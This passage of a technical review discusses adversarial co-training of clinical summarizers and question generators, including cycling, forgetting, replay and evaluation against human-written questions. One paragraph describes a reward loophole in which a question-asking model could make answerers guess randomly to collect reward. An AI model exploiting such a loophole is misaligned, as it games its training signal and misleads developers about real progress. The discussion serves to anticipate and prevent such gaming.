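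A separate model checks that the final question has a stable answer by solving it three times, and all three answers must agree. The best asker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of 1,900 attempts. When it wrote questions without trying any out first, its success rate fell to 16.3%, mostly because the questions were too easy for both models. An asker needs information about its targets, and a question generator can get that information directly by reading the summary.

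In training, the asker receives a reward of 1.0 if exactly one model is right, 0.2 if both are (the question is too easy) and −0.2 if neither is (too hard). Pratt and colleagues found it helpful to score easy questions higher than hard ones, possibly because unclear questions tend to end up in the "too hard" group. They also add a bonus for variety when exactly one model is right, and a much smaller one when both are. They give no bonus when neither is right, so the asker can't increase its reward by asking strange questions that both models get wrong.

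They also point out a loophole, which is that the asker could tell the models to flip a coin. If all the models answered like fair coins, exactly one of the two would match a single checking answer half the time, which is more often than the best asker managed with real questions. Requiring three checking answers to agree would cut that to one time in eight. Pratt and colleagues saw no such behavior, but their training runs used only one checking answer.

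Medium difficulty is the wrong target for questions meant to expose omissions. An answerer with the record always correctly answers the question about the warfarin dose the patient went home on, and an answerer with the summary never does. R-Zero's reward is highest when about half the attempts agree, so this question would earn no reward in either condition. The ambiguous question "What is her warfarin dose?" would earn the maximum if half the answerer's replies from the record were 3 mg and the rest were spread across several other figures. Li and colleagues' measurements show the same problem in mathematics. In the fifth round, 39.5% of all R-Zero's problems were valid, but only 27.6% of those that passed its filter for medium difficulty were. Flawed problems make a solver's answers disagree, so the filter can accept them as usefully challenging.

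*ASK-E*'s two-model test would detect omissions better if the two answerers were copies of one model, one with the record and one with the summary. The gap between them would then come from missing information, not from a difference in ability. Pratt and colleagues accept a question whichever model gets it right, and in 8.8% of Gemini's successes the generally weaker model did. A test for omissions should instead reward the generator only when the answerer with the record is the one that gets it right. If only the answerer with the summary gives the expected answer, the likely causes are a bad answer key or a lucky guess.

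### Simple questions about real medical visits

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on which questions help with clinical notes. An LLM drafted a note from the transcript of a visit, asked the clinician about something missing and updated the draft with the answer. A second version did the same for diagnosis codes. The clinician's part was played by an LLM that could read the finished note from the real visit. Cohen and colleagues trained no model, and the questions were meant to add new information to the note, not to test what it had kept.

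Across 3,000 primary-care visits, the system asked 21,309 questions, each followed by an update. About 9% of these turns made the note or the codes worse. In 39% of the harmful turns, the question asked for something the draft or transcript had already settled, which was the most common fault in the questions. In another 23%, the question asked for more detail than the visit supported.

Much of the harm came from rewriting. In 40% of the harmful turns, the system changed the text even though the answer added nothing. In an example from a public set of consultations, the system asked for the dose of Norvasc, a blood-pressure drug, and received the reply "No information on this". The note's completeness, the share of the reference note's facts it contained, then fell from 63.9% to 61.1%. A redundant question does less damage in a summary test, where it wastes a place in the quiz without altering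 the summary, than in a system that uses failed questions to repair notes.

The researchers also had an LLM rate how much effort each question would take to answer, from 0 to 5. They replayed the sequences of up to five questions and stopped each one at the first question above a chosen level. Notes kept nearly all their gain with the limit at level 2, which covers yes-or-no questions and the recall of one fact. Diagnosis codes continued to benefit from questions up to level 4, such as which part of a knee ligament or cartilage was injured. The gain for notes was small even without a limit, from 46.9% complete with no questions to 48.8% with up to five, so the result is better evidence of which questions helped than of how much questions can help.

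A simple question can still be important. Cohen and colleagues rate effort separately from the consequences of leaving a gap. Asking for a drug's dose scores only 2 for effort, but a wrong dose scores 4 out of 5 for consequences. A filter that removed easy questions would therefore remove the warfarin question and keep a hard question about an irrelevant detail. Importance correlated only weakly with improvement in this study (0.05), so an LLM's importance rating is a rough guide at best.

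### Why facts were missing from the notes

Cohen and colleagues also examined why the first drafts for the same 3,000 visits lacked facts that appeared in the clinicians' finished notes. An LLM read each transcript and assigned a cause to every missing fact. The last column shows whether a question about the transcript could expose the gap:

| Why the fact was missing | Share | Could a question about the transcript expose it? |
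|---|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% | No |
| The clinician saw or measured it but didn't say it aloud | 32.0% | No |
| It was in the transcript, but the LLM left it out | 14.9% | Yes |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% | Sometimes |
| The clinician used everyday words for something more specific | 2.6% | Only in general terms |
| The speech recognition garbled it | 0.8% | No |
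| Other | 5.6% | Unclear |

Only the 14.9% are plainly omissions in the sense used here. The drafts contained about 46% of the facts in the finished notes, so the LLM received but left out roughly 8% of all the facts. These percentages are approximate because no person checked the LLM's labels and the finished notes included history copied from charts.

If a developer writes questions from finished clinical notes but gives the summarizer only the transcript, most of the failures will concern facts it never received. Training on those failures could reward the summarizer for inventing details, such as a plausible blood pressure. A filter that checks each question against the transcript removes these failures from the score, but the next doctor still lacks the information. Supplying the chart as well would give the summarizer the largest group of missing facts, so it could fairly be expected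 to include them. The clinician would still have to provide any examination findings that weren't spoken aloud.

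## Whether alternating training cycles or forgets

Even if every question is fair and important, a summarizer and a question generator trained together can keep adapting to each other without improving. The summarizer adds information that the latest questions cover, drops other information to make room, and has to relearn to include the dropped information a few rounds later.

### A game with three facts

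Suppose a document has three facts with importance 4, 2 and 1, and the summary has room for one. The generator asks about one fact. If the summary lacks it, the summarizer loses that fact's importance and the generator gains the same amount. The generator can't see the summary, and each player in turn chooses the best answer to the other's last move:

| Turn | Who moves | Summary keeps | Generator asks about | Loss |
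|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generator | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Summarizer | Fact 2 | Fact 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Generator | Fact 2 | Fact 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Summarizer | Fact 1 | Fact 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Generator | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | 2 |

Turn 5 repeats turn 1, so the players can continue this cycle forever. A developer who measures the loss only after the summarizer's turns will see 0 every time.

The game also has a balanced solution, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy. Let p be the chance that the summary keeps fact 1, and suppose it otherwise keeps fact 2. The summarizer's expected loss is then 4(1 − p) from a question about fact 1 and 2p from a question about fact 2. These are equal when p is 2/3, which makes the expected loss 4/3. A question about fact 3 gives a loss of only 1, so the generator never asks it. The generator asks about fact 2 two thirds of the time and fact 1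 one third of the time. It asks more often about the less important fact because the summary usually contains the more important one.

If the generator now reads each summary and asks about the omitted fact with the most weight, a summary with fact 1 has a loss of 2, and a summary with either of the other facts has a loss of 4. Switching away from fact 1 would increase the loss, so the summarizer keeps it.

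A summarizer that always includes fact 1 has a loss of 2, higher than the 4/3 in the balanced solution, but its summaries are more useful. If readers need facts in proportion to their importance, it meets 4/7 of their needs, or 57%. The balanced mixture meets only 48%, because it leaves out the most important fact a third of the time to avoid being predictable. Training can therefore stop cycling and still settle on less useful summaries.

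A trained generator may fall between these cases, because it can receive the summary and still ask habitual questions. Suppose it responds to the summary in a share r of its questions and otherwise asks about fact 2. The summarizer's average loss is then 2 if it keeps fact 1 and 4r if it switches to fact 2. Switching lowers the loss only if r is below one half, so a generator that responds to the summary more than half the time prevents this cycle.

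The size of the swings also depends on how far each player adapts before the other moves. In the table, each adapts completely, and the chance that the summary keeps fact 1 swings between 0 and 1. If each instead moves a tenth of the way toward its best answer, that chance eventually swings between about 0.60 and 0.76, and neither of the two main facts disappears.

### Scoring old summarizers against old generators

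Forgetting means losing the ability to answer questions that the summarizer once handled. This can happen without repeating, as when a summarizer stops including follow-up dates in the third round of training and never starts again. In a cycle, the summarizer regains the ability and then loses it again as it and the question generator adapt to each other. Dropping a fact can also be the right decision if the length limit is tight and the summarizer needs the room for something more important.

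To tell these apart, a developer can save both models after every round and score every saved summarizer against every saved generator on the same documents. For the three-fact game with a generator that can't see the summary, the losses are:

| | Generator 1 (asks about fact 2) | Generator 2 (fact 1) | Generator 3 (fact 2) | Generator 4 (fact 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer 1 (keeps fact 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
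| Summarizer 2 (keeps fact 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Summarizer 3 (keeps fact 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Summarizer 4 (keeps fact 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each column shows how successive summarizers perform against one unchanging generator. Losses that repeatedly fall and rise, as here, indicate cycling. A loss that falls, then rises and stays high indicates forgetting, and losses that fall in every column indicate progress. Training logs usually contain only the diagonal, which pairs models from the same round. A single dip on the diagonal, like the early one in RLAC's training, isn't evidence of cycling or forgetting.

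The method has been used for years with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran a tournament among 20 saved versions of each network from a single training run and showed the results in a grid. When they left out matches between versions far apart in training to save computation, a chess-style rating still tracked the image maker's progress, but the image maker's win rate no longer did.

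That shortcut is risky when the aim is to find a cycle, because matches between distant versions can reveal that an old weakness has returned, and a single rating can't represent a situation like rock-paper-scissors, where every player beats one opponent and loses to another. A developer who can't run the full grid would do better to sample pairs from across it. The full grid is practical for short summaries, though. Ten summarizers and ten generators make 100 pairs, so with 200 documents and five questions per document, the answerer must produce 100,000 short answers. If the generators don't read the summaries, they need to write only 10,000 questions, because the same questions can be used to test every summarizer.

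### Forgetting in a wind farm and cycles in Core War

Such a grid revealed both forgetting and relearning in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026). The study trained a controller to steer two simulated wind turbines while an adversary falsified its sensor readings. In one version, called the Arms Race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. The controller from the sixth round had forgotten how to handle ordinary sensor noise, and the one from the ninth had forgotten how to work with accurate sensors. Performance with accurate sensors was lowest around the fourth round and recovered after the sixth, so the controllers were relearning skills they had lost.

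The adversaries also forgot. Later ones disrupted a standard controller less than the first one had. A question generator could similarly stop asking about doses once most summaries include them, and the summarizer could then omit them without penalty.

Quick and colleagues also trained controllers against opponents picked at random from all earlier adversaries and ordinary noise. These controllers did best in nearly every round with accurate or ordinarily noisy sensors, but they too forgot how to work with accurate sensors after the eighth round. In the final comparison, the best Arms Race controller produced 8% more power than a basic strategy in its worst case, while other controllers had worst-case losses of 32% and 39%. Training against a pool of past opponents doesn't guarantee the most robust result.

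The winner was the seventh Arms Race controller, which the researchers picked by its average performance against all the adversaries from its training. Without that comparison, they might have kept a later, worse version. The evaluation used only five wind conditions, so a larger test could easily change the ranking of the training methods. But the advice to compare saved versions before choosing one also applies to summarizers.

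A pool of past opponents reduced cycling more clearly in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to rewrite programs over many rounds, choosing those that did best against earlier champions. They counted a cycle whenever program A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77% fewer cycles when each new program competed against as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest.

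The programs improved even when they faced only the latest champion. Over successive rounds, they beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written programs that they hadn't met during the search, however many past champions they faced. Training can therefore make real progress while cycling, so finding some cycles in a grid doesn't mean that it has failed. However, neither the LLM's weights nor the old champions changed in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about forgetting in a trained model.

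### A critic that lost track of old tricks

The closest evidence from language models comes from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), which trained one LLM as both writer and critic. The writer answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets 1 point for identifying the expert's answer, and the writer gets 1 point if the critic picks the writer's answer instead. Both get a fraction of a point for a tie.

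Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's training pairs from a store of the writer's past answers. When they removed this store, the critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps. They think the writer was rotating through tricks that the critic had forgotten how to detect. Eventually the critic labeled everything a tie and training stalled.

The rewards help explain why training ended that way. In the mathematics experiments, declaring a tie earned the critic 0.55, while guessing between the two answers would earn 0.5 on average. So a critic that can no longer tell the answers apart does best by always declaring a tie. The writer then gets 0.6 for every answer, good or bad, and can't learn from the reward which answers are better.

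For summaries, the equivalent store would hold old summaries, and the generator would keep training on them. Suppose every current summary includes medication doses. A generator that trains only on those summaries gets no reward for asking about doses and may stop. Mixing in earlier summaries that left out doses would keep rewarding those questions, so the summarizer would still be penalized if it dropped doses later.

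With the replay store, training was stable on number puzzles and mathematics, but both players' rewards still swung when the model wrote poems. Its score on held-out poems also swung, though it generally rose. Cai and colleagues note that some of this could arise because several styles of poem are equally good. Training on summaries could swing in the same way, with little harm, if two facts matter about equally and there is room for only one.

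### Information that seemed to be gone

Training against an alternating opponent can also seem to have succeeded before it has. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to guess a writer's native language from English text. They wanted it to use the writer's style, but it relied on topics, for example guessing Swedish whenever a text mentioned Sweden. So they added an opponent trained to predict a text's topics from the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts the text into.

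Training alternated between the opponent and the classifier. First the opponent learned to recover the topics from a fixed representation. Then the classifier changed the representation until the opponent, now fixed, could do no better than call every topic equally likely. But when the researchers let the opponent train again, it recovered the topics accurately, because the classifier had only encoded them differently.

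To fix this, they trained a new opponent in every round, kept all the old ones, and drew one at random at each step of the classifier's training. Hiding the topics from one opponent is then not enough, because the next step may use another. On essays about subjects absent from training, the finished classifier was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary classifier. On Reddit posts from unfamiliar forums it did worse, 22.9% against 25.7%. One of the researchers' analyses showed that the finished classifier still gave weight to some country names.

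Kumar and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a classifier trained against a single opponent that keeps retraining, so we don't know how much the pool itself helps. Their reason for adopting the pool is more useful here. Beating the current opponent proved little, and the problem appeared only when they trained an opponent again on the finished representation.

A developer can test a summarizer in the same way by freezing it and training a new question generator against it. Suppose the old generator's questions were mostly about antibiotic doses, and the summarizer learned to include them but still omits blood thinners. The new generator might find that gap quickly. It will always find something missing from a short summary, so the developer should count only omissions that matter to readers.

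### *Code-A1* and its record of past failures

Another way to prevent forgetting is to store the questions themselves. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with computer programs. One LLM writes a function, and a second reads the code and writes five tests intended to make it fail. The trainer checks the tests against a reference solution, discards those that crash or repeat others, and corrects any wrong expected outputs. Using separate models removes the incentive a single model would have to write easy tests for its own code.

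The trainer also keeps what the researchers call a Mistake Book, a list for each problem of tests that earlier code failed. Each new failure adds one to a test's count, and each pass subtracts one. A test leaves the list when its count reaches zero. When the list for a problem isn't empty, the rewards are

code writer = ½ × (share of stored tests passed + share of new tests passed)

test writer = ½ × (share of its tests that are valid) + ¼ × (1 + share of stored tests passed − share of new tests passed)

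The code writer can't get full marks if it passes the new tests but fails old ones again. The test writer gets a higher reward when its new tests are harder than the stored ones, and half of its reward depends on writing valid tests.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method in experiments with their smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that were correct on three benchmarks:

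| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |
| No record of past failures | 69.66 | 63.94 | 33.73 | 55.78 |
| Test writer can't see the code | 68.66 | 62.99 | 33.34 | 55.00 |
| Fixed human-written tests | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |

Without the record, the average fell by 1.2 points, which put the adversarial method slightly behind fixed human-written tests. Hiding the code from the test writer lowered the average more. This fits the three-fact game, in which a generator does better when it responds to the actual summary, but the experiment measured only code quality, not whether training cycled.

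The researchers attribute the lower benchmark score without the record to forgetting, but the score could also have dropped because the reward became noisier. The record adds tests to each reward, which reduces that noise. Its stored tests came into use only at step 38 of 111, when the model returned to the first problems.

The record may also work less well for summaries than for code. Good code can pass every valid test, so the record of failures can shrink as the model improves. But a short summary will always fail some questions, and the record would fill up with facts that the summary has no room for. The developer would have to limit the record to important facts.

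Removing questions once the summary answers them would not stop the cycle in the three-fact game either. When the summary switches to fact 2, it answers the stored question about fact 2, so that question is removed. Nothing then discourages the summarizer from dropping fact 2 when the generator returns to fact 1.

Keeping both questions permanently helps only if they have enough weight in the score. On the stored pair, a summary with fact 1 loses 1 on average and a summary with fact 2 loses 2. If the latest question is about fact 2 and supplies half the score, the summarizer loses 1.5 by keeping fact 1 and 1 by switching to fact 2, so it still switches. It stays with fact 1 only if the stored questions supply more than two thirds of the score. That fraction is specific to this game, but a developer who sees cycling despite replay could try giving the old questions more weight.

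### Changing sides when the rewards stall

The schedule of alternation also matters. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, studied a model that alternates between writing answers and writing the rubrics that a frozen judge uses to score them. Their method, RACE, switches between the two tasks according to the rewards instead of after a fixed number of steps.

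While learning to write answers, the model produces eight for each prompt. If all eight get high and nearly identical scores, their scores no longer help show which answers are better. When a running average of the share of such prompts passes a threshold, initially 40%, the model switches to learning to write rubrics. It trains on stored pairs of answers that earlier rubrics scored almost equally, and its reward is larger when a new rubric scores the better answer further above the other. Once its reward stops improving, it goes back to learning to write answers. The thresholds adjust during training, aiming for about 25 steps of answer training and 12 of rubric training at a time.

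RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding. A version with fixed phases scored 71.3, one with phases of random length scored 71.4, and one that aimed for shorter phases, of 10 and 5 steps, also scored 71.4. Switching more often between training the answer writer and training the rubric writer therefore didn't help by itself. RACE also made fewer rubric updates, with 200 by the time its answer writer had received 500, compared with 500 for EvoLM, an earlier method with fixed phases. This reduces the number of judgments needed from the frozen judge, because each rubric update requires 1,024 and each answer update 512.

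These results concern rewards that no longer distinguish between answers, which is a different problem from cycling. Chen and colleagues didn't score old answer writers against old rubrics, so their experiment can't show whether RACE reduces cycling or forgetting. RACE's rule could even keep a cycle going. In the three-fact game, the summarizer reaches a perfect score as soon as it switches to the fact the generator is asking about. A rule that reacts to high scores would then start training the generator, which would move to the other fact.

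The rule would need another change for summaries with a tight budget. In RACE, 95.5% of the groups with identical scores contained only high-scoring answers. But a co-trained generator can ask questions that no summary can answer, so the developer should also pause the generator's training when nearly every summary fails.

A study of customer-service chatbots provides much weaker evidence about alternation. Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026), in *RL-ADA*, trained a bank's support agent against a simulated customer who tries to make it choose the wrong action, such as checking recent transactions when the customer needs to dispute a charge. After each match, one of the two trained while the other stayed fixed:

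| Match | Which model had just trained | Support agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.59 |
| 2 | Support agent | 0.68 |
| 3 | Customer | 0.56 |
| 4 | Support agent | 0.64 |
| 5 | Customer | 0.62 |

The agent's win rate rose after each round of its own training and fell after each round of the customer's. But the standard deviation was 0.08 across only two runs, and Narayanan and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.10. Only the drop in the third match exceeds that threshold. On 12 separate scenarios, the number that the agent handled fully correctly rose from three to six.

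Even with more data, this pattern couldn't distinguish cycling from progress, because the final agent never played the first customer. Training stopped when the win rate changed little between two matches, but a stable win rate is poor evidence that two players have settled. In the three-fact game, for example, the loss is exactly 0 after every summarizer turn, although the summary keeps changing.

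### What the remedies cost

No study compares the main remedies on the same summarizer. The evidence for each comes from other tasks:

| Remedy | Main cost | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Show the generator old summaries | Storage | Cai and colleagues found that a critic became unstable without old answers |
| Ask the summarizer old questions | Extra answers to produce and check | Wang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.2 points for code |
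| Keep a pool of old generators | Storage and loading of several models | Fewer cycles in Core War, but mixed results for wind turbines |
| Average over past versions | Running several summarizers after training | It balances the three-fact game, but the studies here didn't test it on summaries |
| Make smaller updates | More training steps | It narrows the swings in the three-fact game, and the studies here didn't isolate its effect |

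Replay takes the least computation to try. Replacing some of the current summaries in the generator's training with old ones hardly changes the amount of computation. Old questions don't have to be generated again, but the answerer has to try each of them on every sampled summary, so adding five old questions to five new ones doubles its work. Old questions are also tied to particular documents, so they help only if training returns to those documents.

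A pool of old generators is more suitable when the summarizer reads each document once, because old generators can write questions about documents they have never seen. A generator with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten saved copies need about 160 GB. Each question still comes from only one copy, so writing it takes no more compute. However, a pool also preserves old faults, so if the first few generators wrote unfair questions, the developer has to remove those generators or check their questions again with the current validator.

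A large pool can also slow the response to new omissions. If the trainer chooses among 20 generators at random, the newest one supplies only 5% of the questions, even though it was trained to find current gaps. Cai and colleagues avoid a similar problem by taking half of the critic's examples from the latest answers and half from the store. The same split would be a reasonable starting point for questions, with more weight on the old generators if the grid still shows cycles.

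Averaging has the strongest theoretical support but is the least practical option. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. In the three-fact game, the summarizer then keeps fact 1 in two of every three rounds and fact 2 in the other, which matches the balanced solution. But each saved summarizer keeps only one fact. To get the balanced result after training, the developer would have to pick a saved summarizer at random for every document, and a family doctor would find the warfarin dose in some discharge summaries and not in others. For discharge summaries, a sound measure of importance and a generator that reads each summary are more promising, because in the game they lead to one summarizer that always keeps the most important fact.

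## Whether gains hold on questions people wrote independently

A summarizer can stop cycling, keep its earlier gains and score well against every saved question generator, yet still leave out what its readers need. Models wrote all the questions behind those scores, so the scores can rise while the summarizer drops facts that the generators rarely ask about.

Testing with another generator is only a partial check, especially if it comes from the same model family. It can expose a summarizer that has adapted to one model's phrasing, but generators may tend to ask about the same content, even across families. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* drew its typical questions from summaries by models from three companies, and the questions were so alike that the researchers added no more models. In astrophysics, the example model's summaries covered the question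 of a study's broader context at a level equivalent to 4.6 out of 5, while five experts rated that question 2.4 on average. If a new generator also emphasized context, gains from covering more of it would hold on the new questions, even though those experts didn't want the change.

### How generated questions differ from people's

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, compared questions about research papers. They took questions that reviewers had asked about papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and had several models write questions about the same papers. Four experts marked each question 1 or 0 on three criteria without knowing who or what had written it. "Effort" means that answering takes thought and not just a quotation from the paper. "Evidence" means that the question builds on particular results or assumptions, and "grounding" means that it concerns this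 paper's actual content and wouldn't suit almost any other. The average marks were:

| Question writer | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Sharma and colleagues trained IntelliAsk-32B to ask better questions, using a reward model fitted to the experts' marks. The other models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

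The total score overstates what carries over to probe questions. "What daily dose of warfarin did she go home on?" would get 0 for effort because the answer can be quoted from the text, yet a discharge summary should answer it. Evidence and grounding are more relevant, and people scored higher than the models on both. Selection probably explains some of that lead, because Sharma and colleagues had filtered about 151,000 reviewer questions down to 15,500, removing short, repetitive, vague and non-technical ones, and the test papers came from the filtered set. About 55% of the content words in Qwen2.5-32B's questions also appeared on the paper's first page, compared with 28% for the reviewers, 26% for Gemini and 17% for o3, so the stronger models were not simply sticking to the introduction.

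People had no such lead on news articles and talks. In *Which questions should I answer?* (Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2024), linguistics students rated from 1 to 5 how much answering a question would help someone understand the text. Questions by GPT-4-turbo averaged 3.75, compared with 3.49 for 61 questions by people, and weaker models scored lower. But most of the GPT-4-turbo questions were about different texts from the human ones, including some three-sentence summaries. Raters gave a 4 or 5 to 80% of questions about those summaries, but to 28% of questions about the news articles, where most of the human questions came from. The result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4-turbo asks better questions than people, though it doesn't support the reverse either.

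The medical evidence is also mixed. In *The Potential of LLMs in Medical Education* (2024), clinicians and models wrote exam questions and answers from health records. Other experts rated the clinicians' work 3.67 out of 5 for including enough key information and the best models' work 3.57, a difference well within the margin of error. The clinicians scored lower than every model on accuracy.

A set of good generated questions can still differ from the questions people ask in length and topic. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared the two for a university chatbot that finds pages to answer students' questions. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the university's pages, and a survey of 89 students supplied 322. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3%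 of the generated ones. The academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones.

A developer who tested only on the generated questions would have wrongly added keyword matching to a search by meaning. Keyword matching raised the share of generated questions with the right page among the top five results from 84.9% to 89.6%, but on the students' questions it lowered the share from 54.5% to 52.7% and made each search take 1.7 times as long. The gap in scores between the two sets wasn't due to the size of the generated set. In 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the number of student questions that had a page to find, the combined search never scored below 82.4%.

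That experiment tested search, not summaries, but a developer who compares summarizers on generated questions runs the same risk. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found that the risk depends on what is being compared. On four collections of documents, generated questions ranked search settings much as human questions did. But when the researchers compared the language models that wrote the answers, the two rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed. Some of that disagreement could be noise, because each ranking included at most five models. Choosing between summarizers is more like choosing between answer writers than between search settings.

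### Checking a note against a list of facts

A developer can also look for omissions without a question generator. LLM judges tested by Fox and colleagues did little better than chance when asked whether anything was missing. In August 2026, the group measured how much it helps to list the facts first.

The planted error is a missing fact in 298 of the researchers' 500 pairs of sound and flawed notes, and an added or altered statement in the other 202. Before planting an error, the researchers repaired the note using a list of the facts in the consultation transcript, which one model wrote and three others audited. They repaired the notes because all 98 of the clinicians' own notes that they checked differed materially from the transcript. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to completely remove a fact failed the researchers' checks.

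A clinic has no sound twin to compare a note with, so the practical test is how often a method flags single notes:

| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, score from 0 to 10, average of eight tries | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, yes or no, average of eight tries | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

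In the version with separate checks, a model lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step audits the list and grades each fact's severity, and the system flags the note only if a critical fact is missing. The single prompt catches more omissions at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it returns only a score, while the separate checks name the missing fact.

On 151 held-out pairs, a judge that gave one overall score rated the version with an omission below the matching sound version 57.0% of the time, counting ties as half. Giving the judge a list of facts raised this to 63.4%, and a method that returned a separate verdict on every fact reached 78.6%. The list itself therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement. Probe questions also produce a separate verdict on each point, which is a reason to prefer them to an overall rating.

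Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit. Sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9%, a small gap because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. When both methods flagged 2.1% of sound notes, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. A score averaged over questions has the same weakness, so developers should report critical omissions separately.

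Both list methods nearly always failed when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else. The rule about critical facts caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57. A fact left off the list also goes unchecked, like one that a question generator never asks about. But the lists recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, which suggests that listing facts is easier for models than deciding which ones matter.

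### Changing the source instead of asking a question

A check from November 2026 needs neither a question nor an answerer. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure how much less probable the summary becomes. Let ℓ(S | X) be the average log-probability per token that a language model assigns to summary S after reading source X, and let X′ be the source with the changed fact. Then

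shift = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Suppose a developer changes the warfarin dose in the hospital record from 3 mg to 4 mg. A summary that gives the dose as 3 mg no longer fits the record and becomes much less probable. The probability of a summary that leaves out warfarin should hardly change, so a small change suggests an omission.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a chosen fact and the other didn't. They measured how often a summary with the omission looked more suspicious than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact gave 0.764 to 0.825 with four language models, compared with 0.640 for the best of the other methods they tried. Single replacements gave 0.713 to 0.779, but this fell to 0.533 to 0.553 when the replacements were mismatched with the facts, so the shift depends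 on the particular fact.

The measure also depends on wording. Rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning changed the summary's probability too, and subtracting that effect left only 0.591 to 0.624. A summarizer trained on this measure might learn to copy the source's phrasing. The method is more promising as an audit, because a summarizer gets no direct benefit from having adapted to a generator's questions or an answerer's weaknesses. But it doesn't choose which facts to test, so people would still have to decide that the warfarin dose matters.

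### A validation protocol

The main test should use questions written by the people who will rely on the summaries, such as family doctors for hospital discharge summaries. These writers should have no part in training and should never see the question generator, its questions or the summaries.

What question writers see matters as much as who they are, because people who work from the full source can end up writing questions much like a model's. *Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (2022) examined an earlier set of questions about discharge summaries, for which medical experts had to write questions that the text could answer. The exact key phrases of the answer appeared in 75% of the experts' questions and 85% of machine-written ones. The experts probably picked an answer first and then wrote a question to fit it.

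Two older datasets avoid this by showing the writers less. For *NewsQA* (2016), people wrote questions after seeing only a news story's headline and summary points. For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), the writers read only an automatic summary or the latest informative note, and imagined they were about to see the patient. A test of summarizers can't show the writers any of the competing summaries, but it can give them what a reader would already know. For the woman with pneumonia, that might be her age, her usual medicines and the reason for her hospital stay. A family doctor who knows she takes warfarin may well ask whether the dose has changed.

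Someone else then looks for each answer in the full record and marks the sentence that contains it. Many questions will have no answer there. Kucia and Gawlik couldn't match 49% of the students' questions to a page because the questions were ambiguous or needed personal or live information. Cohen and colleagues told their question-writing model never to assume a finding that the transcript or draft didn't mention, which limits unanswerable questions but also rules out some that a worried doctor would ask. Unanswerable questions shouldn't count against a summary, but the developer should report how many there were.

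Writers who haven't read the record won't know to ask about unexpected findings. If the chest X-ray had also shown a suspicious nodule, the family doctor would need to know about it but would have no reason to ask. A separate group of clinicians should therefore read the full records and write questions about facts the next doctor must have. The developer should score the two sets of questions separately, since the second group's are more likely to resemble those a model writes.

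At least two people should rate how important each answer is before any summaries exist, using a written rubric. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the severity of omissions without a rubric, agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect). With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, although the models and the set of facts had also changed. In a study by Wu and colleagues, students agreed well on importance after training on 50 questions, and readers preferred summaries that answered more of the questions rated as important.

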